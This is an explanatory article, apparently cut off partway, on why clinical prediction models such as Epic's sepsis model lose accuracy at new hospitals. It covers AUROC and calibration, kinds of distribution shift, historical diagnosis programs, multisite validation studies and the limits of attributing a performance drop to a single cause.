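# Finding the causes of performance loss when clinical AI is validated across hospitals

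## What is compared when a clinical model is tested at several hospitals

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a hospital's data about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death, readmission or a particular disease. Developers usually fit these models to data from the electronic health record (EHR), which holds the tests, vital signs, drugs, codes and notes that a hospital stores in the course of care. Researchers have known since the 1960s that the models often perform worse at a new hospital than at the one where they were built, but they can seldom say why a given model got worse at a given place. The remedy depends on the cause. An engineer can correct a mismatched laboratory code fairly quickly, but a difference between patients that nobody records is much harder to deal with.

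In an invented but ordinary case, Hospital A builds a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a few hours ahead. The model scores 0.85 there on a common measure called the AUROC. Hospital B installs the model unchanged, and it scores 0.74. The difference of 0.11 is the performance drop. Attribution means assigning all or part of that drop to a named cause.

Many differences between the hospitals could explain a drop in performance. Hospital B's patients are older, and more of them arrive by transfer from smaller hospitals. Its doctors order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis, while the emergency department at A orders one for nearly everybody. B's laboratory uses a different analyser and files some tests under different codes. B's researchers decide who had sepsis by reading charts, while A's relied on billing codes. A stricter definition of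 sepsis accounted for at least part of the drop when outside researchers tested the sepsis model sold by Epic, an electronic health record company. Staff at B start antibiotics sooner, so some infections that would have become sepsis at A never do. B's software records the time the laboratory released a blood test result, not the time a nurse drew the blood.

In this field, a "site" is a hospital or health system whose data come from its own patients, staff, equipment and rules, so moving a model to a new site changes all of them at once. Any of these changes could lower the AUROC, and some could raise it, hiding part of the drop caused by others.

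### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis have predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three patients without it have 40%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient with sepsis with each patient without it gives six pairs. The model ranks the patient with sepsis higher in every pair except 30% versus 40%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an average AUROC of 0.5.

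*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* points out that the ROC curve depends only on the ranks of the predictions, so it cannot measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as calibrated if, among all patients who get the same risk estimate, the share who have the outcome equals that estimate.

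A model can lose either property and keep the other. For example, a crude hypothetical sepsis model sorts patients into two groups, flagged (predicted risk 50%) and unflagged (predicted risk 10%). It is used at hospital A and two other hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital C: sepsis is rarer | Hospital D: few high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients, with / without sepsis | 100 / 100 | 25 / 100 | 20 / 20 |
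| Unflagged patients, with / without sepsis | 100 / 900 | 25 / 900 | 100 / 900 |
| Observed risk if flagged (predicted 50%) | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Observed risk if unflagged (predicted 10%) | 10% | 2.7% | 10% |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Hospital C has fewer septic patients than A, but they resemble those at A, and the model again flags half of them and a tenth of the other patients. It therefore ranks a random septic patient above a random non-septic patient just as often, and the AUROC stays at 0.70. But the predicted risks are far too high, adding up to 155 expected cases when only 50 occur.

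The predictions are simple to correct if the hospital knows its own sepsis rate. Hospital A had one septic patient for every five others and Hospital C has one for every twenty, so the odds for each prediction should be a quarter of what they were. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 4, which is 20%, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 36, which is 2.7%. Statisticians make this correction by adjusting the model's intercept, its constant term. However, according to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, an accurate figure for the local outcome rate is hard to get when the model is in clinical use.

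At hospital D, by contrast, both predicted risks are exactly right, but the AUROC still falls to 0.57 because the model flags very few patients and most pairs consist of two patients with the same score. The model is as correct at D as at A, but D's patients are harder to tell apart. A team that looked only at the AUROC would worry about D and miss the problem at C.

### Kinds of validation and kinds of shift

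Internal validation tests a model on patients held back from the data used to develop it. Temporal validation, which some authors count as a form of external validation, uses later patients from the same hospital. External validation tests a fixed model on patients from a site that did not supply its development data. The model has to stay fixed because a hospital that refits it to its own records is testing a different model. Separating temporal from external validation helps when looking for the cause of a performance loss. A hospital usually has much the same laboratory, staff and catchment area a year later, so a loss found in temporal validation has fewer possible causes.

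These scores also vary by chance. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* includes a simulation in which models trained on 10,000 patients were tested on 1,000 datasets from the same source, and the error still varied from one dataset to the next. If a hospital has only a few dozen sepsis cases, evaluators should calculate a confidence interval for its score before trying to explain a difference in performance.

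To describe real differences between sites, researchers write X for a patient's recorded inputs and Y for the outcome. Then p(X) is the distribution of the inputs at a site, and p(Y|X) is the outcome risk for patients with given inputs. Two kinds of change follow:

- Covariate shift: p(X) differs between the sites, while p(Y|X) stays the same.
- Outcome shift, which many authors call concept shift: p(Y|X) differs, so that patients with the same recorded inputs have different risks at the two sites.

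Covariate shift often reflects a change in patient mix (also called case mix), the distribution of patient characteristics and severity at a site. Chen and colleagues give the example of rural hospitals, which see more chronic obstructive pulmonary disease than urban ones. Their example of a change in p(Y|X) is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose one-year relative survival rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013 as treatment improved. A model fitted to the earlier patients would underestimate survival in the later ones. Terms vary between papers: Chen and colleagues call a change in p(Y|X) "label shift", while others drop the requirement that p(Y|X) stay the same under covariate shift, arguing that in practice several things usually change at once.

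Hospital D shows only covariate shift, but Hospital C shows both kinds of shift. The risk of sepsis among flagged patients fell from 50% to 20%, which is an outcome shift, and the share of patients who were flagged fell from about 17% to 12%, which is a covariate shift. Both changes occurred only because sepsis had become rarer. The two terms therefore describe patterns in the data without identifying their causes.

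Missing information makes the distinction even less clear. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* cites a comparison of people referred to sleep clinics with people in the general population. Selecting people from the general population who matched the clinic patients on every measured characteristic did not give equivalent prediction performance, because the measurements did not cover everything that gets a person referred. The two groups contained different kinds of people, but in the data this difference appeared as different outcomes for the same X.

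The largest obstacle to attribution is confounding, where two differences between sites occur together and a comparison of the sites cannot separate their effects. If hospital B has both older patients and a different analyser, the drop in performance from A to B reflects both differences combined. The same paper conjectures that shifts occur together more often than not, and one of its own examples supports this. A model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein, was developed on hospital specialists' patients and did worse in general practice, with lower sensitivity (the share of real clots it caught) and lower specificity (the share of clot-free patients it cleared). The paper attributes this to the disease being less common in general practice, but rarity alone does not lower sensitivity or specificity. When sepsis became rarer at hospital C, the crude model still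 caught half the cases and cleared nine tenths of the rest. In the thrombosis example, something else must have changed along with the frequency, such as how advanced the clots were or how the doctors examined the leg.

### Where the differences come from

Some sources of a performance drop are under the control of whoever runs the study. Others are inherent in the way hospitals produce data.

Overfitting belongs to the first group. An overfitted model relies on patterns that occurred by chance in its training patients. These patterns do not hold in new patients, even at the same hospital, so a properly conducted internal validation should detect overfitting.

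Information leaks are harder to notice. A leak is information in the training data that would not be available when the model is in use. Suppose developers take the records of septic patients up to the onset of sepsis, and the records of everyone else up to discharge. Events that typically come shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then mark a patient as safe. The model can use these events to score well at hospital A without predicting sepsis, but it loses that advantage when hospital B tests it on patients as they come. Part of the apparent drop is then due to the inflated score at hospital A. A different kind of leak affected CheXNet, a well-known model for reading chest X-rays. Its developers at first divided their data by image instead of by patient, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The model still did poorly at other hospitals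 after they corrected this, so both groups of causes can affect the same model.

Researchers can also control, at least in principle, differences in definitions, such as what the outcome means and which codes identify the inputs. Two hospitals may both use LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests, and still give equivalent tests different codes.

The last item in this group is applying a model to the wrong question. A model from 1997 estimated the risk of death for pneumonia patients under usual hospital care. Its developers wanted to know which patients could safely go home, and they stated their assumption that low-risk patients would face a similar risk there. The assumption failed for patients with asthma, who survived more often than other pneumonia patients because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. They would not have had that protection at home. Chen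 and colleagues class this case under changes in p(Y|X), as a failure to account for treatment policy. It can also be seen as a model that correctly estimated risk under hospital care being used to judge risk at home. The second reading seems more useful because it shows why adjusting the weight on asthma by hand is not a solution. The adjusted model would still be a model of risk under hospital care.

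The first inherent source of difference between hospitals is disease itself. Diet, genes, medication and environment vary between regions, and so does the frequency of the diseases they cause. Many diagnoses also include several subtypes, some easier to predict than others, so a model can appear to perform better at a new hospital than at its original one if the new hospital has a larger share of patients with the easier subtypes.

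Hospitals also differ in how data get into the record. Their instruments, reagents and billing incentives vary, as do the tests their clinicians order and when they order them. Many values exist only because a clinician chose to order the test. A flexible model can exploit these patterns. For example, it may use the fact that a laboratory test took place at a weekend, or that an X-ray came from a particular machine, if that fact was associated with the outcome at hospital A. Radiologists do something similar when they ask who ordered a film and why. However, such an association can be real at hospital A and still not hold at hospital B.

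Occasionally a model has separate parts that let its developers check one of these sources directly, though this is rare among EHR models. A system for retinal scans made wrong referral decisions in 5.5% of cases on its internal test set and in 46% on images from another type of scanner. Its first stage mapped the layers of tissue in the image, and its second stage used the map to decide on referral. The developers retrained only the first stage on images from the new scanner, and the error rate fell to 3%. This is good evidence that the errors came from the different appearance of the images and that the referral stage was sound.

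It is still unclear how much of the usual drop each group causes. The researchers who proposed this division in 2024 argued that inherent sources probably cause many failures, but they knew of no experiment that had measured the relative contributions of the two groups.

### Early attempts to move a model

The first probabilistic program for diagnosis already contained a theory of what changes between hospitals. In 1961 Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, applied Bayes' rule to 33 possible diagnoses, one of them "normal", in patients with suspected congenital heart disease. For each diagnosis the program multiplied its frequency by the probability of each of the patient's symptoms given that diagnosis:

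P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × …

Warner and colleagues expected disease frequencies and patients' ages to vary between populations. They expected the frequency of each symptom in each disease to stay the same, writing that these figures "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". Hospital C is an example of this. If they were right, a new hospital would only have to supply its own disease frequencies.

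In *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Toronto, Veasy and Warner tested the program at its home hospital on 202 sets of findings that three physicians had recorded on 74 patients. The program listed the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 1% in 90% of cases, compared with 88% for the physicians. Its performance also depended on who recorded the findings, which is more relevant to how well it would transfer to other hospitals. With the same program and laboratory, the average probability given to the correct diagnosis was 73% using the findings of an experienced paediatric cardiologist, but 50% using those of a resident who saw largely the same patients.

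The program then failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall followed up with data from three sites and found similar failures between them, which they attributed to differences in the conditional probabilities that Warner had expected to stay constant. About a decade later, the physician Alvan Feinstein argued that the idea of probabilistic diagnosis was flawed because the accuracy of observations, the frequency of diseases and even the definitions of findings varied from place to place.

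Several of these differences occurred together when researchers tested a London program for diagnosing jaundice on 144 patients at two Stockholm hospitals. The program, which was based on data from 319 London patients, put only 49% of the Stockholm patients in the right one of twelve diagnostic groups. Stockholm had more alcoholic cirrhosis and less acute viral hepatitis. Even after the researchers standardised for the frequency of each disease, nausea, itching, weight loss and several other symptoms were more common in London, and the Stockholm patients had reached hospital about two weeks sooner after their first symptom. The researchers thought admission policy was an important reason. When they gave the program probabilities calculated from the Stockholm patients, it classified 97% correctly. However, they tested it on the same patients used to calculate those probabilities, so the gap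 between 49% and 97% exaggerates how much accuracy the program lost in the move from London.

The most widely tried program of the period came from Leeds, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a system for acute abdominal pain. They dropped questions that clinicians interpreted differently. Even so, Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, describes two problems when the system was used elsewhere. Referral policies differed, which changed the disease frequencies, and clinicians understood some of the terms differently, which changed the conditional probabilities. Other hospitals had to train their staff before they could use it properly. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tried the system in eight centres with 16,737 patients, and by Hasman's account diagnostic accuracy rose from 45% to 65%. That trial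 compared periods with and without the computer, so it is evidence that the system was useful outside Leeds, but it does not measure how much accuracy the program itself lost when it was moved.

Not every program failed. In *Transferability of Medical Decision Support Systems Based on Bayesian Classification*, Zagoria and Reggia (1983) used probabilities from a large, distant database of stroke patients to classify the causes of 100 local strokes. They found the results "surprisingly accurate" compared with those of physicians and those based on cheaply gathered local probabilities, and concluded that for some medical problems such systems might transfer better than most people believed.

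De Dombal had been more doubtful. In the first issue of *Medical Decision Making*, he questioned whether a probabilistic system built on one site's data would work at others, since large surveys showed that both the frequency of diseases and the way they presented varied so much. He also reported that probabilities pooled from many sites did much better at each contributing hospital than probabilities borrowed from another site, though not quite as well as the hospital's own.

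## What external validation studies find, and what they cannot explain

A recent study of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program, included more than 800,000 patient encounters but only nine hospitals. More patients make the model's score at each hospital more precise, but researchers need more hospitals to explain why the scores differ, and hospitals are harder to add than patients.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

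Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model is a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up a patient's inputs using the same weights at every hospital. Epic derived the weights from more than 400,000 encounters that took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

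In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis.

Much of the argument that followed was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,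 and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The two sides had therefore measured different things, and Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

The sepsis model uses antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order partly reflects the doctor's judgement. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss in a later evaluation that used only data from before septic patients had received treatment or tests.

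Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a reply quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a reasonable objection to the reported number of alerts, but it doesn't apply to the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

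Epic's figures and Michigan's come from different hospitals and different years, and they use different definitions of sepsis and different rules about which scores to count. The definition and the timing probably explain much of the gap, but one comparison is not enough to work out how much each of the four differences contributed. To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers would have to score the same patients under several definitions, as some have since done.

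At other hospitals, AUROCs for the first version of the sepsis model have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the sepsis model averaged 0.65 in that meta-analysis, which is below the range Epic had given. But Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, averaged 0.79, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.80. So moving to new hospitals does not lower every model's AUROC by 0.1 or more, even among models built by the same company.

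### Nine hospitals and too many differences

The sepsis model did better at some hospitals than others. To look for a pattern, researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared its performance at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

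That explanation is plausible, but data from nine hospitals can't support a much stronger conclusion. As in the example of hospital C, a change in how common sepsis is does not by itself alter the AUROC, so if the AUROC falls as sepsis becomes more common, something else about the patients or their care must also be changing. Higher rates of cancer and multiple illnesses could be responsible, but hospitals with many cancer patients also tend to take more transfers, keep patients longer and order more tests.

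The usual way to separate such influences is a regression across hospitals:

AUROC = b₀ + b₁ × sepsis rate + b₂ × share with several illnesses + b₃ × share with cancer + everything else

Here b₁ is the change in AUROC when the sepsis rate rises by one point and the other two traits stay the same. To estimate it, researchers need hospitals that differ in their sepsis rates but have similar shares of cancer and multiple illness. Suppose instead that the share of cancer patients is always exactly twice the sepsis rate. Then a loss of 0.02 for each point of sepsis and a loss of 0.01 for each point of cancer predict the same AUROC at every hospital, and researchers could not tell which explanation is right however many patients they studied.

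Real traits are less tightly linked, but their effects are still hard to separate. If each pair of the three traits had a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated b would be 6.8 times as large as with unrelated traits. A study would then need about 61 hospitals to be as precise as one with nine hospitals and unrelated traits. In practice, the answer would depend on the one or two hospitals that break the pattern, such as a cancer centre with little sepsis, and those hospitals are likely to be unusual in other ways too.

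A small study can also examine only a few hospital traits at once. An equation with three traits and a baseline estimates four values from nine data points. With eight traits, it would fit any nine AUROCs perfectly, even random ones. The 800,000 encounters do not help, because they make the nine AUROCs more precise but do not add hospitals.

The pattern also does not hold in general. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite for ovarian tumours. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and the diagnostic models ranked patients better at the cancer centres, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 against 0.85 to 0.93.

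### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They applied the same written definition of sepsis everywhere and collected the scores in real time after each system had switched the model on.

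| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | Academic referral centre | Academic referral centre | Six academic and community hospitals | Safety-net hospital |
| AUROC, one result per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every score counted, sepsis at any later point in the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Stays with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
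| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

Wong and colleagues offer three explanations for the differences. The model may be better at detecting sepsis that began before patients arrived than sepsis that starts in hospital. Referral centres have more complicated patients. And the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which some hospitals obtain faster than others. The first two explanations fit the table quite well, but they are hard to tell apart because the two referral centres are also where most sepsis began after patients had left the emergency department. The blood count explanation fits less well, since MetroHealth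 left out more cases than Oregon or Emory and still had the highest AUROC.

The number of scores per patient is the only trait in the table that puts the four systems in exactly the same order as the AUROC. It may affect performance because, in the per-stay analysis, a single score above the threshold is enough to make a false alarm, so a patient with 93 scores has more chances of one than a patient with 11. This cannot fully explain the result, because Michigan also came last when the researchers counted every score separately. A match across only four sites is also weak evidence. Four sites can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those match the AUROC, one in each direction. A trait unrelated to performance would therefore match about one time in twelve. It is easy to think of a dozen such traits, and about one of them would be expected to match by chance.

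The counting method even changes which hospitals the model appears to work well at. Its performance was 0.05 higher at Emory than at Oregon with one result per stay, but 0.03 lower with every score counted. Researchers would need to establish which hospital the model works better at before trying to explain the difference.

It is also hard to call this an external validation, because each health system had already tuned the model on its own patients. The study therefore compares four related models at four places, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the untuned model would have done. The study's better evidence on transfer comes from the old version, which kept running silently in the background with fixed weights. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Differences in weights or in the written definition of sepsis cannot explain that spread, but differences in practice could,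 because the definition depends on whether a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics.

The new version outperformed the old one at all four systems. This comparison is stronger than the one between hospitals because both versions scored the same patients against the same outcomes, so the improvement must come from the change of model. But the new version had a different algorithm, local tuning and other changes made to address criticisms of the first, so the improvement can only be attributed to these changes together.

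### What a small drop shows

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, seems to have transferred well to another health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 205,005 emergency department encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites, and the researchers concluded that the model's performance was robust and varied little.

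The two studies do not establish that Sepsis Watch is more portable than Epic's model, because the hospitals, patients and outcome labels all differed. Summa's results come from emergency departments, where sepsis may be easier to predict if Wong and colleagues are right. The four sites also belong to one health system, so they probably share more software, laboratory methods and rules than unrelated hospitals would. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients.

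AUROC can also stay steady because the effects of different changes cancel out. Suppose a different laboratory system lowers a model's AUROC by 0.05, while a larger share of straightforward cases raises it by 0.05. If the hospital then starts to admit more complicated patients, the loss will appear, and staff may attribute all of it to the patients when the laboratory data are partly responsible. A small drop shows that the model ranks patients well under the conditions of the test, but not that the hospitals are alike or that their differences don't affect the model.

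Which measure stays steady also matters. Valan and colleagues report areas under the precision-recall curve from 0.177 to 0.252, with the highest site about 40% above the lowest. This measure summarises what share of flagged patients have sepsis as the threshold varies, and it depends strongly on how common the disease is. In the Epic study, for example, MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon, but only 20% of its alarms were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, where sepsis was three times as common.

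In the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to predict sepsis, the AUROC fell only mildly at a hospital that had supplied no training data. But on the organisers' other score, which rewarded timely predictions, the predictions at that hospital were worse than making none.

### Chance and real differences

The drop from 0.85 at the invented hospital A to 0.74 at hospital B could be partly due to chance. If B's test included 50 patients with sepsis and 950 without, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.82. This excludes 0.85, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With ten times as many patients, the interval would narrow to about 0.71 to 0.77. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group.

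De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, used records of 11,931 patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke caused by bleeding around the brain. The records came from 14 cohorts, each a trial or registry. They fitted a model of recovery to 13 cohorts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested on every cohort. The AUROC averaged 0.74 but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

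Some of that range is noise. The Leeds cohort of 117 patients scored 0.66, but its confidence interval, 0.52 to 0.79, includes the average. Noise is unlikely to explain the extremes. The lowest score came from a trial called IMASH, and its interval of 0.45 to 0.59 lies well below the average. The interval for the best cohort, 0.82 to 0.86, lies well above it.

Why the model did so badly on IMASH remains unclear. IMASH had no data on the size or position of the burst aneurysm, which are two of the model's six inputs, so the researchers had to estimate them statistically. But the model scored 0.73 on a Chicago registry that lacked the same two inputs. De Winkel and colleagues attribute the IMASH result to patient mix, although they estimated that the model should have scored 0.78 on the IMASH patients if its predictions had been right. The cohorts also came from four continents and three decades,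 and recovery was measured on different scales and at different times.

Meta-analysts often describe such variation with a statistic called I², the share of the variance between results that exceeds what chance would produce. It was 92% for the stroke model and 97% for Epic's Deterioration Index. These figures sound alarming, but they say little about how large the differences are. The variance of the measured AUROCs is roughly the sum of two parts:

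variance between measured AUROCs ≈ variance between true AUROCs + sampling variance

Suppose the true AUROCs differ between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05. If every hospital includes 50 septic patients in its validation, as hospital B did, the sampling error is about 0.04 and I² is 60%. If every hospital includes 500, the sampling error falls to 0.013 and I² rises to 94%, even though the true AUROCs differ as much as before. Large studies of hospital records will therefore nearly always produce a high I².

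The standard deviation of 0.05 in this example is realistic. Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, a plain-language summary of research by van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025), gives it as the typical variation in a model's AUROC between settings, based on 469 models with at least one external validation. A model that averages 0.70 can then be expected to score between 0.60, which is poor, and 0.80, which is good. More validations would give more precise estimates of the average and the spread, but would not reduce the spread. Most models have only one or two external validations, too few to measure a given model's spread directly, so van Leeuwen and colleagues propose estimating it with the help of the other models in the registry.

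A model's weights also depend partly on chance, because a different sample of patients would have produced different ones. Ordinary confidence intervals ignore this. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the total uncertainty of a validation result into a part from the development sample and a part from the validation sample. In their case study, the development sample accounted for 12% of the variance of the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted risks, but for 78% of the variance of the calibration slope, which indicates whether predictions are too extreme. A hospital that only wants to know whether a finished model works on its patients can ignore the uncertainty from the development sample. That uncertainty matters when explaining a drop in performance, because noise in the weights can look like a difference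 between hospitals. For instance, if the developers had very few transplant patients, their weight for transplants may be far off, and the error would affect few predictions at their own hospital but many at a transplant centre.

### How far results vary across models

The broadest evidence comes from intensive care. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies of machine learning models that predict patient deterioration. Only 84 of the models had been externally validated. Their AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in external than in internal validation, and about half lost more than 0.05. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140, far more variation than chance would produce.

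A large gain in performance at a new hospital suggests that its patients were easier to rank, and some of the losses must have occurred because patients were harder to rank, as at hospital D. So a model can do well when it moves from one hospital to another, while a model built the same way at the second hospital does badly at the first. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that researchers also train a model on the new hospital's own data to estimate the performance achievable there.

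Their review also includes a rough test of whether models lose performance because hospitals define and measure outcomes differently. Death is easy to define and reliably recorded, while sepsis and kidney injury depend on definitions and on the tests that doctors order. If inconsistent outcomes caused most of the loss, models that predict death should lose less. The difference was only 0.003, but its 95% interval extended about 0.02 in either direction, more than half of the average loss, and the two groups of models differed in other respects. The result is some evidence against outcome definitions being the main problem in general, but it does not show how much they matter for a particular sepsis model.

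The average loss of 0.037 may understate the loss at a new hospital. Seventy of the 84 studies used one or both of two public American datasets, MIMIC and eICU, and MIMIC comes from a single hospital. Researchers who plan an external validation may also build more robust models than those who do not.

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true AUROC in a new setting would fall, was much wider, from 0.660 to 0.983. The prediction interval is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy a model. However, the 34 studies tested different models, and 25 of them reported only development or internal validation, so the interval mixes differences between hospitals with differences between models,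 definitions and prediction times. It does not show how much one model's performance will change when the model is used at a new hospital.

Testing a single model in many places gives better figures for how much performance varies between them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its average AUROC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. Observed deaths averaged 65% of the number predicted, with a prediction interval of 23% to 189%. The model might therefore predict about four times as many deaths as occur in one new place and only about half of them in another. Calibration generally varies more between places than ranking does, and a review that collects only AUROCs will not show this.

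### Whether a model has to work everywhere

Van Calster and colleagues conclude from this kind of variation that no model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its AUROC showed no steady decline between 2001 and 2011, but the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. A successful test in 2001 would therefore have been little evidence of its accuracy in 2011. In their view, even good results at dozens of hospitals would not guarantee good results at the next one. They want researchers to build fewer new models and test promising ones in many more places.

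Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health*, draw a different lesson from the same variation. They imagine a model at hospital A that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection and helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, which does not share A's policy of restricting antibiotics, adopts the model and gets poor results. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for A to stop using it. A model may predict well because it picks up local practice, and requiring it to work everywhere can produce one that is mediocre everywhere. They would rather ask whether a model is useful where doctors will use it, and whether it stays useful there.

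The two papers agree that hospitals should test a model on their own patients and keep monitoring it, and that one good result elsewhere does not guarantee it will work. Van Calster and colleagues even question the rule at some journals that a paper presenting a new model must include an external validation, since it may tempt authors to report the one setting where the model did well. The papers differ mostly in whose decision they address. One hospital can ignore a model's results at another, but a company that sells the model to hundreds of hospitals cannot. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year also cannot learn much from its own data alone.

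There is still a good case for external validation. The developer's figures for the first Epic model looked respectable, and hospitals that relied on them could not tell that the model might do much worse under a different definition or with different patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that developers rarely intend a model for only one hospital, and that test sites should match the intended use. A model for German hospitals needs testing at a range of German hospitals, and a poor result in a country with fewer resources would not count against using it in Germany.

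Futoma and colleagues' own example adds another reason. The model's failure at hospital B led to the discovery that it depended on hospital A's antibiotic policy. Hospital A needed to know this too, because the model could fail there if the policy changed. But the poor score at B only prompted the search for a cause, and someone had to learn how the two hospitals prescribed antibiotics to find it.

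## Why records alone often cannot identify the cause

A model that predicts long hospital stays after lung surgery lost accuracy when researchers tested it on another hospital's patients. The two hospitals did a different mix of operations, processed blood pressure readings differently and may have sent patients home by different rules. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* concludes that the study could not determine how much of the loss came from each source. Having too few patients is part of the difficulty in cases like this, but some causes are also not identifiable, meaning that even complete records of every patient who ever visits either hospital would not reveal them.

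A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine its value. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition for a parameter, which is that no two of its values produce the same distribution of data. Suppose a blood test comes back positive for 20% of patients. Perhaps 20% have the disease and the test is perfect, or perhaps 11% have it and the test also comes back positive for a tenth of the healthy patients. Testing a million more people would confirm the 20% very precisely but would not help us choose between the two explanations.

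### Different patients or different care

Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that comparisons between hospitals can have the same problem. Outcomes may differ because two hospitals treat different patients or because they give similar patients different care, and both explanations can fit the records exactly. They give an example small enough to check by hand.

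Hospitals E and F have 1,000 patients each, of whom 300 at E and 700 at F have sepsis. The records contain only a risk flag, which is wrong for 10% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die within 30 days, compared with 20% of the others. A given patient therefore faces the same risk at either hospital.

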